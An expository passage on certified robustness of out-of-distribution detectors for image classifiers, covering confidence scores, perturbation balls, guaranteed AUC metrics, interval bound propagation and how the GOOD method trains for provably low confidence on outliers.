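# Certified robustness of out-of-distribution detectors within perturbation balls

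## What does a certificate for an outlier detector promise?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that fall outside the problem a machine-learning model learned to solve. An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none fits. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, will give a picture of a chimpanzee one of those ten labels, sometimes with high probability. A detector flags such pictures so that a person can step in or the system can move to a safe state.

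A detector should flag outliers, also called out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the in-distribution inputs that the classifier learned to label. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) describes this difference as a semantic shift, meaning that the input belongs to a class that never occurred in training. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs from CIFAR-100 (a hundred other classes, including pickup trucks) are near outliers, which are hard to tell from in-distribution inputs, while the house numbers in the SVHN dataset are far outliers.

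A certificate is a proof that the detector's score for one outlier image, and for any version of it within a fixed distance, cannot exceed a given bound. The bound's usefulness depends on the score, the distance and the method of combining results over many outliers.

### Confidence as a detection score

A classifier with K classes computes K numbers f₁(x), …, f_K(x) for an input x, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The confidence is the largest of these:

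pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)),  Conf(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x).

A classifier's confidence lies between 1/K and 1, where K is the number of classes, so with ten classes it is at least 0.1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed confidence as a detection score, with high values meaning "looks in-distribution". The raw value can mislead, since their classifier for handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. The ranking was still informative, because a correctly classified digit scored higher than a noise image in 90% of pairs. That percentage is the AUC, the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier. Guessing gives 50%.

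A detector accepts an input x if its score h(x) is at least a threshold τ and flags it otherwise. Certificate research has mostly used confidence as the score. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) chose it in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* because it is easy to interpret and detects outliers no worse than other scores.

A classifier can also learn to be unsure. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second term to the usual training loss and fed it a large set of unrelated images, the training outliers z:

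loss = E[ −log p_y(x) ] + λ · E[ −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(z) ].

E is an average. The first term is the ordinary classification loss for an input x with label y. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the classifier's output on an outlier, which is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K. The weight λ was 0.5 for images. On outlier datasets held back from training, Outlier Exposure raised the average AUC from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 64.9% to 92.2% for Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set. The training outliers had to be real and varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images instead, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and did not get better at detecting new outliers.

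### Why clean performance is not enough

All of those figures are for unperturbed outliers. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) introduced the certified detector GOOD in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. They also measured how well ordinary detectors work when an attacker adjusts each outlier to raise the classifier's confidence in it. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hardly visible. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC, in percent, was as follows.

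| Outliers | Plain, clean | Plain, attacked | Outlier Exposure, clean | Outlier Exposure, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| SVHN | 87.7 | 10.6 | 97.6 | 3.7 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 88.9 | 13.6 | 98.9 | 20.0 |
| Uniform noise | 90.8 | 56.4 | 98.7 | 75.7 |

An AUC of 11.0% is far worse than guessing. In nearly nine out of ten pairs of an altered outlier and a real CIFAR-10 photograph, the detector rates the outlier as more in-distribution. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, Outlier Exposure does slightly worse than the plain classifier it had improved on.

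Much of this comes from the loss, whose second term lowers the confidence at each training outlier but doesn't constrain the points next to it. A CIFAR image also has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, and small changes to them add up. If the score is roughly linear near z, with slope wᵢ in the i-th value, then moving every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score increases it by about ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|.

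Newer detectors have the same weakness. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked plain confidence on CIFAR-10. Averaged over six outlier datasets, the AUC was 57.8% when pixels could move by 2/255, 25.1% at 4/255 and 3.8% at 8/255. Six other published detectors all fell below 20% at 8/255. Their proposed defence did much better, at between 51% and 59% depending on the underlying score, but that is still close to guessing, and the defence comes without a proof.

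### The ball and the attacker

A proof about "slightly changed" inputs requires an exact definition of the allowed changes. The allowed inputs form a perturbation ball, which contains every input within a radius ε of the original z. Work on images uses two ways of measuring this distance.

- In the l∞ (l-infinity) ball, z′ is allowed if |z′ᵢ − zᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i. Each value may move a little, all of them at once.
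- In the l2 ball, z′ is allowed if √(Σᵢ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)²) ≤ ε. The total Euclidean length of the change counts, so an attacker can spend it all on a few pixels.

For l∞, both GOOD and ProoD (Meinke et al., 2021) also require z′ to be a valid image, with values between 0 and 1. Radii in l∞ and l2 are not directly comparable. An l∞ ball of radius 0.01 around a CIFAR picture has corners at Euclidean distance 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.55, so covering it takes an l2 ball of about that radius. The distinction matters because the two main ways of computing certificates suit different balls. Interval bound propagation pushes lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer and suits l∞, while randomized smoothing averages the model's output over noisy copies of the input and suits l2.

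The threat model lists what the attacker may do. In GOOD and ProoD, the attacker replaces an outlier z with any point in its ball, trying to get the highest possible score, but cannot alter in-distribution inputs. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a broader threat model that lets the attacker perturb both kinds of input. Attacks on in-distribution inputs also work. When Stoica and colleagues lowered the scores of in-distribution images by changing pixels by up to 8/255, the AUC of plain confidence dropped to 27.9%.

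Meinke and colleagues give two reasons for leaving this direction out. First, an imperceptible change should never make an outlier pass as in-distribution, whereas a genuine photograph with an odd perturbation might reasonably count as atypical. Second, robustness on in-distribution inputs tends to reduce classification accuracy, and they wanted to avoid any loss. The first reason is valid but incomplete, since the guarantee does not cover someone who wants to set off false alarms, for instance to make a vehicle stop.

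Within this threat model a certificate for z is a number u(z) such that

h(z′) ≤ u(z) for every z′ in the ball around z.

For the CIFAR-100 chimpanzee, one GOOD model is proven to keep its confidence below 22.7% everywhere in the l∞ ball of radius 0.01, where the lowest possible confidence is 10%. A perturbation within the same ball makes the Outlier Exposure model overconfident. The proven bound holds against any attack that stays inside the ball, whereas a failed attack in testing may only mean that the attack was weak. A certificate can also be vacuous, meaning true but useless, like the bound "confidence is at most 1", which holds for every classifier.

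### From single bounds to an AUC

Let x be a random in-distribution input and z a random outlier. Write M(z) for the highest score anywhere in the ball around z, a(z) for the highest score that an actual attack found there, and u(z) for the certified bound. There are then four versions of the AUC:

- AUC = P( h(x) > h(z) ), on clean outliers.
- Worst-case AUC = P( h(x) > M(z) ).
- Adversarial AUC, or AAUC = P( h(x) > a(z) ).
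- Guaranteed AUC, or GAUC = P( h(x) > u(z) ).

The worst-case AUC is the one that matters, and nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic network because M(z) is out of reach. The other two enclose it. An attack finds a real point of the ball and u(z) is an upper bound on the whole ball, so a(z) ≤ M(z) ≤ u(z) for every outlier. Any x that scores above u(z) therefore scores above M(z), and any x above M(z) is above a(z), which gives

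GAUC ≤ worst-case AUC ≤ AAUC.

Strictly, this requires the guaranteed figures and the attack results to come from the same outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed the guaranteed figures on full test sets but ran their computationally heavy attacks on 1,000 images from each, so sampling may cause small discrepancies.

The strict ">" is deliberate. Standard software counts a tie as half a win, so a detector that gives every input the same score gets 50%. With the strict inequality it gets 0%, and so does a vacuous bound of 1, because no confidence exceeds 1. This is why Outlier Exposure has a GAUC of 0.0 throughout GOOD's CIFAR-10 results. That zero means only that nothing was proved, while the AAUC of 11.0% is evidence that the detector actually fails.

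An AUC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector has only one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, fixes it: choose τ so that 95% of in-distribution inputs score at least τ, and report the share of outliers that get through,

FPR95 = P( h(z) ≥ τ ).

A lower FPR95 is better. Replacing h(z) with a(z) or u(z) gives an adversarial or a guaranteed FPR95, and the order now reverses, so the guaranteed figure is the largest. Definitions of FPR95 differ between papers. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The AUC is the same under either definition. FPR95 can be high even without an attacker. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark of difficult outliers from inside the ImageNet validation set, the lowest FPR95 that any of 21 detectors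 reached with any classifier tested was 64.4%.

### Sixteen pairs

A toy example shows how these measures can differ. Suppose four in-distribution inputs have scores 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and there are four outliers. Pairing each input with each outlier gives sixteen pairs, and each AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the in-distribution input scores higher.

| | Scores of the four outliers | Pairs won | Accepted at τ = 0.6 |
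|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 | 15/16 (AUC) | 1 of 4 |
| After an attack | 0.5, 0.65, 0.7, 0.93 | 12/16 (AAUC) | 3 of 4 |
| Certified bound | 0.7, 0.85, 0.92, 0.97 | 9/16 (GAUC) | 4 of 4 |

On clean outliers, the detector misranks one of the 16 pairs, scoring an in-distribution input at 0.60 and an outlier at 0.7. After the attack it misranks four, because 0.60 is below the scores of three outliers and 0.90 is below the one at 0.93. With the certified bounds, 0.60 is below all four outliers, 0.90 is below two and 0.95 is below one, so at most seven pairs can be misranked. The worst-case AUC is therefore between 9/16 and 12/16.

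With only four in-distribution inputs, accepting 95% of them means accepting all four, so τ can be no higher than 0.60. At that threshold, the detector accepts one of the four outliers before the attack and three after it. All four bounds lie above the threshold, so the guaranteed false positive rate is 100%. The GAUC is still better than one half because it gives credit for every in-distribution input that scores above a bound, and most of them do, while the threshold depends on the least confident input. Raising τ to 0.9 would reject one legitimate input in four, but it would also guarantee that two of the four outliers are rejected under any allowed perturbation.

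Real detectors behave this way too. Meinke and colleagues trained ProoD on nine groups of animals from ImageNet and tested it on photographs of aircraft. The clean AUC was 99.8% and the GAUC was 67.4%, while the clean FPR95 was 0.5% and the guaranteed FPR95 was 100.0%. Their attacks also got 100.0% of the aircraft past the threshold, so a loose proof does not explain the poor guarantee. The GAUC alone therefore gives much too good an impression of what the detector guarantees at the usual operating point.

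### Which outliers the proof covers

Every certified figure above applies only to balls around the outliers in a test set. A stronger guarantee would bound the score of every possible outlier. Meinke and colleagues considered the corresponding worst-case AUC but dropped it, because a single outlier with a high score would push it close to zero.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such outliers. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves, under a mild condition on the network, that multiplying almost any input x by a growing number α makes a ReLU network's confidence tend to 1. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions of the input space. Once α is large enough, αx stays in one region, where the gaps between the class outputs grow in proportion to α. The theorem does not apply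 directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, but it shows that ordinary training leaves confidence uncontrolled far from the data.

A GAUC on SVHN covers only images of house numbers and changes of at most ε to them. Another kind of outlier or a larger radius requires new bounds, which may be vacuous. Bitterwolf and colleagues contrast guarantees like theirs, which hold for individual inputs, with an earlier type that bounds the detection rate over a whole distribution. In use, the operator sees only the altered image z′ and its score, not the original z. If the detector accepts z′, the certificates rule out that it came from any outlier whose bound lies below the threshold, but they don't rule out any other origin.

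## How does interval bound propagation limit an outlier's confidence?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies an outlier z by computing a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, starting at the pixels and working towards the output. The limits on the last hidden layer then give a limit on the confidence.

### From pixels to neurons

For an l∞ ball of radius ε, the first limits are

lo₀ = z − ε,  up₀ = z + ε.

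Bitterwolf and colleagues also clip these limits to the range 0 to 1, so a pixel with value 0.005 can vary from 0 to 0.015 when ε = 0.01.

Layer m of a ReLU network multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a weight matrix Wₘ, adds a vector bₘ and replaces every negative result by zero, which is the ReLU function, ReLU(t) = max(0, t). A neuron rises with an input that has a positive weight and falls with one that has a negative weight. Its largest possible value therefore combines the upper limits of the first kind of input with the lower limits of the second. To write this down, split the matrix into Wₘ = Wₘ⁺ + Wₘ⁻, where Wₘ⁺ keeps the positive entries, Wₘ⁻ keeps the negative ones, and both have zeros elsewhere. In the form that Meinke and colleagues use, one step is

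upₘ = ReLU( Wₘ⁺ upₘ₋₁ + Wₘ⁻ loₘ₋₁ + bₘ )
loₘ = ReLU( Wₘ⁺ loₘ₋₁ + Wₘ⁻ upₘ₋₁ + bₘ ).

These limits hold by induction on the layers. They hold for the pixels by the definition of the ball. Suppose they hold for layer m−1, and let v be the output of that layer for some z′ in the ball, so that loₘ₋₁ ≤ v ≤ upₘ₋₁ in every entry. Since Wₘ⁺ is non-negative, Wₘ⁺v ≤ Wₘ⁺upₘ₋₁, and since Wₘ⁻ is non-positive, Wₘ⁻v ≤ Wₘ⁻loₘ₋₁. Adding these inequalities and then bₘ gives the upper limit on Wₘv + bₘ. The ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both sides preserves the inequality. The lower limit follows in the same way.

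An equivalent version is cheaper to compute. It describes each interval by its centre μ and its half-width r, and passes both through the matrix:

μₘ = Wₘ μₘ₋₁ + bₘ,  rₘ = |Wₘ| rₘ₋₁,

where |Wₘ| contains the absolute values of the weights. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put the total cost at about two ordinary passes through the network. When they trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one pass over the data took 3.5 seconds with IBP and 1.5 seconds without it. An earlier certified training method that computes more elaborate bounds took two minutes.

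The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. The *TorchLean* paper (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for verifying networks in the proof assistant Lean, lists rounding among the ways a guarantee can fail for the network that actually runs, and cites earlier work that exploited numerical error to refute robustness claims. Rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up keeps the bound valid for the exact mathematical output, but not always for the computed output, because the rounding error of a sum depends on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that when a system may add in any order, limits computed with one order can fail to contain a result computed with another.

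### From neurons to confidence

The last layer has no ReLU. It computes one number per class, the logit fₖ = wₖ·v + cₖ, from the last hidden layer's output v. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(fₖ) shows that only differences between logits matter:

pₖ = 1 / Σⱼ exp( −(fₖ − fⱼ) ).

GOOD therefore bounds each difference directly. With lo and up for the limits on the last hidden layer,

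fₖ − fⱼ ≤ Dₖⱼ = (wₖ − wⱼ)⁺·up + (wₖ − wⱼ)⁻·lo + cₖ − cⱼ.

This is the same splitting into positive and negative parts, now applied to the difference of two rows of weights. There are K² such differences, and Dₖₖ = 0. Replacing each fₖ − fⱼ by its upper limit makes every term of the sum as small as the limits allow, which makes the fraction as large as possible:

Conf(z′) ≤ maxₖ 1 / Σⱼ exp(−Dₖⱼ)  for every z′ in the ball.

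The exponential makes this bound loosen quickly as Dₖⱼ grows. With ten classes and the same value D for every pair of different classes, the bound is 10% at D = 0, 23% at D = 1, 69% at D = 3 and 94% at D = 5. At D = 10 it is 99.96%, which is practically vacuous. The 22.7% that GOOD guarantees for the CIFAR-100 chimpanzee would correspond to a D just under 1.

Bounding each logit separately and subtracting the lower limit of fⱼ from the upper limit of fₖ is simpler than bounding the difference directly, and still valid, but looser. If neuron i of the last hidden layer has an interval of half-width rᵢ, it adds |wₖᵢ − wⱼᵢ|·rᵢ to the direct bound and (|wₖᵢ| + |wⱼᵢ|)·rᵢ to the bound built from separate logits. The second amount is never smaller, and it is strictly larger when the two weights have the same sign. For example, if both logits give a neuron the weight 3, the neuron has no effect on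 their difference, but the separate bounds combine its highest value in one logit with its lowest value in the other. Gowal and colleagues also bounded the difference directly to certify class labels and found a small but consistent improvement, especially in smaller networks.

Even if every Dₖⱼ is exact, the confidence bound can be loose, because the differences may reach their maxima at different points of the ball and the sum over j combines these maxima. Taking the maximum over classes k does not loosen the bound further, because maximising over inputs and classes gives the same result in either order.

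### Two neurons that cannot peak together

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes is small enough to follow by hand. The outlier is z = (0.5, 0.5), the radius is 0.1, and the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),  f₁ = 5h₁ + 5h₂,  f₂ = 0.

At z, both hidden neurons are zero, the logits are equal, and the confidence is 0.50, the minimum for two classes. Both inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6. The weight on x₂ is negative for h₁, so h₁ is largest when x₁ is highest and x₂ is lowest, which gives an upper limit of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

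| Quantity | Limits from IBP | True range in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| h₁ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| f₁ − f₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Confidence | at most 0.881 | at most 0.731 |

Every bound is exact until the last step, which adds the maximum of h₁ to the maximum of h₂. These maxima occur at different points, since h₁ reaches 0.2 only at the corner (0.6, 0.4) and h₂ only at (0.6, 0.6). When both neurons are active, their sum is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.2. The sum is also at most 0.2 when only one is active, so the true gap between the logits never exceeds 5 × 0.2 = 1.

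In the same network, bounding the difference between the logits can also give a tighter confidence bound than bounding each logit separately. Adding 3h₁ to both logits changes no probability, and the difference is still 5h₁ + 5h₂, with a bound of 2. With separate bounds, f₁ = 8h₁ + 5h₂ can reach 2.6 while f₂ = 3h₁ can be as low as 0, so the bound on the difference becomes 2.6 and the confidence bound rises to 0.931.

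### Why the limits widen with depth

IBP stores one interval per neuron and does not track how neurons depend on one another. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates this with x − x, which is always 0 but which interval arithmetic bounds between −1 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. In the two-neuron network, x₂ enters h₁ with weight −1 and h₂ with weight +1. These contributions cancel in the sum, but IBP misses the cancellation because it takes absolute values before adding.

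*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) shows that for a two-layer network without ReLUs, the smallest correct box around the output has half-widths |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|ε. In the example without its ReLUs, W₂W₁ is (10, 0), so the exact half-width of the gap is 10 × 0.1 = 1. The product |W₂||W₁| is (10, 10), so IBP gives 2. The paper defines tightness as the ratio of the exact width to the IBP width, which is 0.5 here and would be 1 if IBP were exact.

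The loss compounds with each layer. Consider a layer that rotates the plane by 45 degrees, with the matrix (1/√2)·[1 −1; 1 1]. Eight such layers make a full turn and return every input unchanged, so a square of half-width 0.1 should end with the same half-width. But after every layer IBP encloses the tilted square in an upright box, which multiplies the half-width by √2. After eight layers it is 1.6, sixteen times too large. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) calls this the wrapping effect. ReLUs also lose information. When a neuron's interval contains zero, IBP keeps the two end points of the output but, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains, discards the relation between the neuron's input and output.

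Mao and colleagues prove that a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden units has an expected tightness of about 0.056 before training, so IBP's intervals are about eighteen times too wide. The tightness falls with the square root of the network's width and exponentially with its depth. By their formula, six linear layers with at least 500 units between them have a tightness of at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Making all the weights smaller doesn't improve the tightness, because it shrinks the exact and the computed intervals by the same factor.

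### Why training can tighten them

The IBP bound is a formula in the network's weights, so ordinary gradient descent can lower it. Certified training works this way, and GOOD applies it to the confidence bound on training outliers. In the example, one way to lower the bound is to shrink the weights of 5 to 1. The bound on the gap then drops from 2 to 0.4, and the confidence bound drops to 0.599. The true worst-case gap drops by the same factor, to 0.2, so the network is more robust, but the bound on the gap is still twice the true value.

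The other change removes the cancellation by setting both weights on x₂ to zero and both biases to −0.5, so each hidden neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − 0.5). IBP now bounds the gap by 5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1, which is also its true maximum. The new network matches the old one wherever both old neurons were active, but its output doesn't depend on x₂. At the input (0.5, 0.4), the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.

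Tightness involves a similar tradeoff in general. For a two-layer linear network, Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact only if, for each input and each output, all the paths between them through the hidden layer have the same sign. When no weight is zero, this means that only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d product matrix can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10. They also prove, for linear networks and under conditions on how fast the weight products change, that training with the IBP loss increases tightness. Their measurements on a small convolutional ReLU network for CIFAR-10 agree with the theory. They measured tightness for very small balls around the inputs and compared the results with adversarial training, which trains on attacked images without computing any bound.

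| Training method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 |

These networks had to certify class labels around in-distribution inputs. GOOD doesn't attempt this, so their accuracy losses don't carry over to it, but the gain in tightness does. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the GOOD model that lowers the bound on every training outlier had an AUC of 54.7% under attack and a guaranteed AUC of 54.2%, a gap of only 0.5 points. ACET, a method that trains on attacked outliers, did better under the attacks that Bitterwolf and colleagues ran, with an AUC of 74.5%, but its guaranteed AUC was 0.0%.

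Gowal and colleagues checked tightness another way, by comparing IBP with a much slower solver on networks trained with IBP. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, IBP could not rule out an error on 68.44% of test images, compared with 67.96% for the solver. At radius 2/255 the figures were 55.88% and 49.98%, so IBP's bound was looser by about six percentage points.

Training with tighter bounds usually doesn't give better results. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with several bounding methods. IBP training certified 86.8% of test images at radius 0.3. Training with CROWN, which tracks each neuron's limits as linear functions of the pixels and is much tighter on ordinary networks, certified 70.2%. They propose that a tighter bound can be harder to minimise. For a ReLU whose interval contains zero, CROWN picks one of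 two straight lines as the lower limit, depending on which side of zero the interval extends further. A tiny change in the weights can switch the line and make the loss jump, which the gradient doesn't reflect. IBP's loss is continuous and less sensitive to changes in the weights. Their experiments on several datasets and architectures support this account. They also prove that with a perfect optimiser a strictly tighter method would never do worse, so the problem lies in the optimisation. The problem persists in practice, and according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods have IBP at their core.

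### What interval analysis can and cannot prove

A loose bound may come from how a particular network computes the detector's score, rather than from the score being hard to certify. Baader, Mirman and Vechev prove that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function so closely that its IBP bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum. A trained classifier's confidence is such a function, so in principle there is always another network with nearly the same scores and nearly exact IBP bounds. In one of their examples, two ReLU networks compute the same function, which falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, but on that interval IBP gives an output range of 0 to 1.5 for one network and the correct 0 to 1 for the other.

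The tolerance δ matters because exact results are often impossible. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives an example with three points on a line: −2 and 2 have a negative label, and 0 has a positive one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be correct within any radius below 1 of each point. A simple ReLU network achieves this, but there is no ReLU network for which IBP can prove it at all those radii. Such a classifier must switch sign exactly halfway between neighbouring points, so its output is zero at −1 and at 1. The paper proves that whenever a network gives the same output at two points, IBP's range for some box strictly between them includes that output. Some box inside (−1, 1) therefore has a range that contains zero, so IBP cannot prove the middle point's label for any radius that covers that box.

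The same paper proves that, for any radius α up to 1, IBP cannot certify any network with one hidden layer on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. At α = 0.5, IBP already fails at nine points. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) extends the negative results to tighter methods. Even the most precise method that treats one neuron at a time cannot analyse any ReLU network that computes max(x, y) exactly on all boxes.

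The three-point theorem is less of an obstacle to outlier detection than it looks, because it concerns proofs around all three points, and GOOD and ProoD need proofs only around outliers. Let 0 be the outlier and −2 and 2 the in-distribution inputs, with a low score meaning "outlier". The boundary no longer has to lie halfway between the outlier and each in-distribution input, so a continuous score can equal −1 everywhere between −1 and 1 and rise to +1 at −2 and 2. By the approximation theorem with δ = 0.5, some network follows this score closely enough for IBP to prove it negative at every radius below 1 around the outlier. The contradiction in the impossibility proof does not arise, because the score needs no certified margin around the in-distribution inputs.

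These theorems prove that a suitable network exists but don't show how to get it by training. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the positive result from the ReLU to most common activation functions and shows that no efficient procedure can construct the network.

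## How does GOOD train a classifier to have provably low confidence on outliers?

GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection) keeps the usual classification loss and adds a term that lowers the IBP upper bound on confidence for training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2020 as the first method to certify low confidence on outliers that resemble the in-distribution data. The only earlier guarantees came from Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), by two of the same researchers, which adds density models of the in-distribution data and the outliers to the classifier. CCU's confidence provably approaches 1/K far from the training data, and CCU also gives bounds around noise images. Those bounds hold in ellipsoids whose shape depends on the data. With thousands of pixel values, an ellipsoid must be very large to contain a whole l∞ ball, and CCU's bound over such a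 large region is too loose to be useful. Even for uniform noise, the bound was higher than the classifier's confidence on every in-distribution test image, which makes the GAUC zero.

### Why the bound itself is a poor training target

In logarithmic form, the confidence bound from IBP is

log Conf(z′) ≤ maxₖ −log Σⱼ exp(−Dₖⱼ),

where Dₖⱼ is the upper limit on the logit difference fₖ − fⱼ over the ball. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that minimising this expression directly causes numerical problems, above all early in training, when the Dₖⱼ are very large. The derivative shows why. For a fixed k, the slope with respect to one Dₖⱼ is

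exp(−Dₖⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(−Dₖᵢ).

The sum includes exp(−Dₖₖ) = 1, so the slope is at most exp(−Dₖⱼ). When Dₖⱼ is 100, the slope is less than 10⁻⁴³, which is too small for gradient descent to lower the bound.

GOOD therefore trains on a simpler and looser bound. Let D be the largest of all the Dₖⱼ. Every term exp(−Dₖⱼ) is at least exp(−D), so the sum of K terms is at least K·exp(−D), which gives

log Conf(z′) ≤ D − log K.

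This bound would be weak as a certificate, because with ten classes it exceeds 100% confidence once D passes 2.3. Bitterwolf and colleagues use it only for training and compute all their reported guarantees with the tighter formula. Both bounds have the same minimum, a confidence of 1/K at D = 0.

Lowering D also narrows the intervals. The interval for fₖ − fⱼ runs from −Dⱼₖ to Dₖⱼ, so its width is Dₖⱼ + Dⱼₖ, which is at most 2D. D can be small only if the logits are nearly equal at the outlier and IBP can prove that they stay nearly equal throughout the ball.

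The simpler bound has a slope of 1 however large D is, but now the size of D is a problem. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 it can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, which is about 2.3 for a ten-class network that guesses. GOOD dampens it with a logarithm:

L(z; ε) = log( D²/2 + 1 ).

For ten classes, with the same value D for every pair of different classes, the numbers are as follows.

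| D | Slope of the original log bound | Slope of GOOD's loss | GOOD's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.20 | 3.93 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.02 | 8.52 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.002 | 13.1 |

When D is large, halving it lowers GOOD's loss by about 1.4, whether D started at 1,000 or 100. Outliers with very large bounds therefore still contribute to the gradient without dominating it. When D is small, the loss is close to D²/2, so training focuses on the outliers whose bounds are still comparatively high. A reviewer of Bitterwolf and colleagues' paper called this choice of function "a bit adhoc". The choice rests on trial and error as well as on the argument above, since training became less stable without the logarithm, the square or both.

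In the two-neuron network that illustrated IBP, shrinking the output weights lowers D from 2 to 0.4 and GOOD's loss from log 3 ≈ 1.10 to 0.08.

The full training loss has the same form as Outlier Exposure's, with a different second term:

loss = E[ −log p_y(x) ] + κ · E[ L(z; ε) ].

The weight κ is 0.3 for MNIST and 1 for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

### Raising the radius slowly

This loss has an easy but useless solution, which is to give all ten classes the same probability for every input. The outlier term is then zero, and the classification loss is only 2.3. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that adding the outlier term at full strength from the start makes the network collapse to this solution, and that it doesn't recover.

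Gowal and colleagues saw a similar instability when they trained classifiers with IBP to have certified class labels. They had to start with a radius of zero and raise it gradually. GOOD does the same and also raises κ gradually. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, training starts from a network that already has low confidence on clean training outliers and continues for 900 epochs (passes through the in-distribution training set). The radius reaches its full value at epoch 204 and κ reaches its full value at epoch 298.

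The final radii are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. A perturbation of 0.3 can turn a black pixel dark grey. The network for SVHN and CIFAR-10 has five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by three fully connected layers.

The training outliers are 50 million images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection built by searching for nouns. Each batch contains 128 in-distribution images and 128 outliers, so 900 epochs over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images use 45 million outliers, and a typical outlier appears about once. A low confidence bound on a new image therefore can't come from memorising outliers.

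One reviewer thought GOOD would be hard to apply to a real problem because it has many settings to tune. Meinke and colleagues later had this difficulty when they ran GOOD's code on CIFAR-100 with the CIFAR-10 settings, and the classifiers stayed below 25% accuracy.

### Leaving out the hardest outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues removed CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, but the remaining "outliers" still included other pictures of dogs, trucks and the rest of the CIFAR-10 classes. If an outlier shows a dog, the loss pushes confidence toward 10% on that picture and on everything within 0.01 of it, while the classification term pushes confidence up on very similar dogs. The network can lower its confidence on the outlier only by becoming less confident on the dogs in CIFAR-10.

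Quantile training avoids much of this conflict. In every batch, GOOD computes L(z; ε) for all the outliers and sorts them. The share q with the lowest values gets the worst-case loss, and the others get L(z; 0), the same loss on the clean image alone:

outlier term = (κ/M) · [ Σ L(z; ε) over the easiest ⌊qM⌋ outliers + Σ L(z; 0) over the rest ].

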